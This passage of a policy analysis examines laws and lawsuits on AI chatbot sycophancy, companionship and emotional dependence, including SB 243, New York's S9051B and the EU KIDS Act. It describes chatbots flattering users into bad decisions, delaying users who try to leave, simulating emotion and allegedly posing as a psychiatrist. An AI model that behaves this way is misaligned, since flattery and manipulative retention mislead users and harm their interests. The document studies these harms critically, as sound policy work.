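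Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. JCOTS sees no useful distinction between companions and general chatbots that people use for company. The distinction is even less useful for sycophancy, since the woman with the weak shop plan went to ChatGPT for business advice, not friendship.

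The protections for minors usually apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexually explicit content.

Connecticut has an unusually strict test. A company may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar test in *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but the governor vetoed it. These tests are hard to meet because almost any language model is capable of almost any reply. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one reply in a million and sends minors ten million replies a day, it will do so about ten times a day. Most other states require "reasonable measures" instead,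 which is easier to meet but leaves more room for argument about what a company should have done.

### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has become a model for several other states. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video-game characters and smart speakers. JCOTS reports concerns that these exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots from the law. But ChatGPT doesn't seem to qualify as a tool used "only" for productivity, because people also use it for company.

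The law gives adults and minors different protections:

- **All users:** The company must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service. It must also state that companions may not suit some minors. It has to disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.
- **Users the company knows are minors:** The company must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

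SB 243 does not restrict flattery, unwarranted agreement, simulated affection or pleas to stay when a user says goodbye. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The shop owner would have no claim under this law, because praising a weak plan doesn't violate it.

Few users are likely to see the break reminder. In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day with ChatGPT. The law also doesn't define "continuing" in the "continuing" interactions to which the reminder applies, so a teenager who spends two hours with one companion and then two with another might never see it.

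From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and which procedures they follow. Suppose one company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000. Its chatbot may have become better at detecting people in danger, gained more users, or made more people desperate. Readers can't tell which from the report, because the law limits it to the information the law lists, which excludes the number of users and what happened to them afterwards.

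The enacted law leaves out two stronger measures that legislators had considered. One analysis from the California Legislature describes a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes audits with a public summary. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the legislature changed the bill at the industry's request.

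A second law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), companies must also assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and undergo an independent audit.

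An audit could reveal much more than a count of referrals does. But the audit reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so outside researchers may be unable to check whether an auditor tested long conversations or only single replies. The time limits will have failed if minors use several apps or an adult's account to spend as long with chatbots as before.

### New York's ban on flattering minors

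New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. Some concern suicide, secrecy or sexual content, but others are behaviours that many users like:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
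- presenting replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

The law covers general assistants as well as companions. It exempts businesses' internal systems. It also exempts customer service chatbots and research or technical tools, provided they can't discuss anything else. The attorney general, whose office helped develop the bill according to the New York State Senate, can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

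A company may give a user these features only after checking that the user is an adult, and it can't take the user's word for it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that everyone therefore gets the child's version until they prove their age. For adults, this works like a candid default that lasts until the age check. After that, the company can turn the flattery back on without asking whether they want it. Lawmakers could have kept the benefit of the default by requiring companies to leave flattery off unless an adult chooses it.

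The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. When a child confides in a chatbot and it answers that it is proud of them for speaking up, the reply might count as illegal flattery or as harmless encouragement. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the think tank, told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News republished, that the law's wording makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

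It is also unclear how much flattery breaks the law, which covers features that produce it "at any point" in an interaction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12 per cent of one model's replies. At that rate, if each reply is independent, a child who receives ten replies has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of being overpraised at least once. The same model's rate for chemistry was 0.3 per cent, which reduces the chance to 3 per cent. On a strict reading, many ordinary conversations could therefore break the law.

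A maximum rate on a published set of test conversations would be easier to enforce. The attorney general can issue regulations and could set one that way. The tests should measure agreement as well as praise, because otherwise a company could comply by removing compliments while its chatbot still endorsed children's mistakes.

S9051B may also miss some of the ways companions delay users who are leaving. The law forbids pleading with a child to stay, because that is an emotional appeal. But "before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses no emotion and doesn't flatter the user. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, it kept adults chatting about six times as long as a polite goodbye did. The attorney general could add this tactic to the list if it counts as simulating companionship.

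### The EU's test of emotional dependence

The European Commission proposed its KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would forbid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It would apply to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small, monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games couldn't switch on an embedded chatbot automatically.

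The European test suits harms that build up slowly because it concerns the effect of the whole design, whereas New York's law lists forbidden outputs. In Roeingh's example, an AI companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message seems harmful, but months of them could lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people.

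However, companies would have to predict when attachment will become dependence, and the same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, even though training produces much of this behaviour.

Whether a chatbot passes a test for dependence will depend heavily on how regulators measure it. Kirk and colleagues' loose definition put 23 per cent of their participants in the "dependency" group, and almost any chatbot might fail a test that used that definition.

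A comparison between two designs would be more useful. A company could remove a feature that might make children dependent from a random half of its existing young users, whereas giving children such a feature would be hard to justify. Suppose that three months later 6 per cent of those who still have the feature report repeated failed attempts to cut down, against 4 per cent of the others. The feature then accounts for two cases in every 100 users. Regulators would still have to decide whether that makes dependence "likely".

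Like New York's law, the proposal limits a chatbot's memory of what minors have told it. The evidence that memory causes attachment is weak, since memory made little difference to most results in Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults. Sycophancy is a better argument for the limit, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a user's profile made them agree inappropriately more often.

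Limiting a chatbot's memory can also be dangerous. Brinsa repeats the think tank's example of a child who tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. New York's law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. The European proposal allows a chatbot to reuse information when safety requires it.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published broader draft rules on human-like AI services, covering adults as well as children. The draft barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal, required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and forbade emotional companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The rule about leaving is the easiest of these to test. A rule about design goals could fail to cover a chatbot that became hard to leave through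 training on ratings, without anyone intending it.

### Suing over design

Courts can also make companies pay for harmful design. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, so people suing social media companies have focused on features such as infinite scroll. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. JCOTS also reports that New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.

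The New Mexico case concerned hidden quality. *K.G.M.* is closer to an internality, because users could see the features and kept using them. It shows that a company can be liable for a design even if its users like it.

Chatbot cases have produced less guidance. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, so those cases won't establish whether a companion's design was defective. Other suits make a variety of claims, which remain allegations:

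| Who is suing | Company | Allegation | Main failure alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged his suicide | A dangerous product |
| Kentucky (January 2026) | Character.AI | Deceptive and addictive design hooks minors | Hidden quality and internality |
| Pennsylvania (May 2026) | Character.AI | A chatbot called Emilie posed as a psychiatrist | Hidden quality |
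| Florida (June 2026) | OpenAI | Its marketing implied that ChatGPT had clinical expertise | Hidden quality |
| Eight states (October 2026) | OpenAI | ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults | Hidden quality and harm to minors |

A suit over flattery would probably be harder to win than one over a false medical licence, because the plaintiff must show that the flattery caused the loss. Many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, so the natural comparison is with a candid version of the same assistant. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 owners signed leases after flattery, compared with ten after candid advice. If ten of the 40 would have signed even with candid advice, the chance that flattery caused any one of the 40 leases is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 per cent. That meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

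If 25 of the 40 owners would have signed even after candid advice, the chance that flattery caused any one lease falls to 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5 per cent. All 40 could then lose in court, even though flattery caused 15 of the leases. People must also realise that they have been harmed before they sue, and Sharma and colleagues found that many people who held false beliefs after talking to a chatbot expressed no regret. State attorneys general, however, can sue without waiting for users to complain.

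### The case against copying social media rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, compulsory time limits and rules against sycophancy. It favours parental controls, teaching children about AI, procedures for conversations about suicide, and more research.

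ITIF cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic advice even when it is bad, and concludes that removing sycophancy would take away the reason many people use chatbots. But an internality would also lead people to choose bad advice because it is pleasant, so their preference doesn't show that they benefit. ITIF's complaint about vague definitions is much stronger. One user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic, and New York's law offers no way to decide who is right.

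ITIF would let parents decide how sycophantic a child's chatbot can be. This allows for differences between families, but parents will look for the setting only if they already know that sycophancy is a problem. JCOTS also objects that such controls leave parents to manage different settings on many products.

Age checks that rely on identity documents exclude adults who don't have them and can reveal who is asking a chatbot about illness or sexuality. ChatGPT instead estimates age from signals such as the times of day someone is active, but adults it mistakes for minors have to verify their age with a selfie. New York's law responds to some of these concerns by requiring companies to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also generally delete the information straight after the check.

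ITIF instead proposes a "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps must check. Adults would reveal nothing, but a child whose parents never set the flag would get the adult version. Whether the flag is the better choice therefore depends partly on how many parents would set it, which a trial could measure.

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) raised a different objection, that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the final law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework help, according to Brinsa. The law doesn't require companies to withdraw these tools, because an AI tutor can explain algebra without flattering the student. But companies might withdraw them anyway if one flattering reply could cost $25,000,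 which is another reason to set a maximum rate.

Restricting companions could deprive lonely people of something valuable. ITIF points out that a shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that chatbots are available at night when friends are not. In a survey that JCOTS cites, 35 per cent of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental-health professional. The trials described earlier found that companions relieve loneliness for a while, but found little lasting benefit. These benefits are a good reason not to ban companions outright, but they don't justify letting companions plead with people who are trying to leave.

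### Acting on incomplete evidence

JCOTS accepts there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it still recommends legislation. Its main argument is that governments waited too long to regulate social media, while companies kept the relevant data to themselves and their voluntary measures often failed. Good studies take years, and companies can change their products in the meantime.

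JCOTS also says that the independent evidence linking social media to poor mental health is unsettled, which weakens the comparison because we can't tell how much harm earlier laws would have prevented. The argument is more convincing for a ban on manipulative farewells than for a ban on simulated emotion. Users would lose little if the first proved unnecessary, but the second would take away comfort that many people value and should therefore need stronger evidence.

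Several of JCOTS's proposals would change a chatbot's behaviour towards adults without removing their choice. By default, chatbots would limit their sycophancy and wouldn't present themselves as human. They would let everyone leave without manipulation. Adults could create an account to use a more intimate version. Users would also get a summary of their time after each session and a break reminder every two hours.

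In August 2026, JCOTS described the available policies as untested. It wants a review one year after any Virginia law takes effect, using companies' risk assessments, incident reports and complaints. But contented users would not complain even if they were harmed, and a fall in complaints could come from a better model instead of the law, because companies release new models every few months.

Lawmakers could make the review more informative by phasing in the rule. Each company would give the candid default to a random half of its adult users first, and to the other half six months later. Independent researchers could compare the two halves while both used the same model. They could measure how many people switched back to flattery and, among those who agreed to a follow-up, how often they regretted acting on the chatbot's advice.

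### Why adults mostly get notices

The strongest rules on design protect minors, and adults get much less.

| Rule | What it changes for minors | What adults get |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 12 state laws | Limits on manipulation and rewards for use | An AI notice and help in a crisis |
| SB 243 | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | An AI notice if they might be misled, and help in a crisis |
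| S9051B | A ban on flattery, simulated emotion and other features | The minors' version until the company checks their age |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | A ban on features likely to create dependence | No protection of their own, though they may share a chatbot redesigned for minors |
| JCOTS's proposals | Stricter defaults that parents can loosen | Candid defaults, easy exits and break reminders |

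One reason is that regulators can overrule a child's choice with less evidence than they need for an adult's. Another, political reason is that a presidential order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exemption. Congress hasn't passed a chatbot law, but the House of Representatives has approved a bill that follows the same pattern, with crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

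AI notices are a poor substitute for design rules if the aim is to reduce the influence of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither a banner identifying the chatbot as AI nor an explicit warning about sycophancy reliably reduced that influence. Believing that the adviser was an AI didn't protect Cheng and colleagues' participants from it either. The notices may still serve a different, sensible aim by stopping some people from mistaking a chatbot for a human.

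Laws that require warnings can also be challenged in court. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring mental-health warnings on social media. Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, reports that the group believes the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Rules on what chatbots may say could face First Amendment challenges too, though JCOTS notes that people still dispute whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

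A notice about how the assistant behaved in tests might do better on both counts. For example, an assistant could state beside its verdict on a business plan that it had praised 80 of 100 weak plans in an independent test. The shop owner could use that figure to judge the praise she received. American courts have also generally been more willing to uphold laws that require statements of plain fact than laws that require disputed warnings. Before requiring such a notice, a state should test it on people about to make a real decision, and drop it if they follow bad advice as often as people who see no notice.
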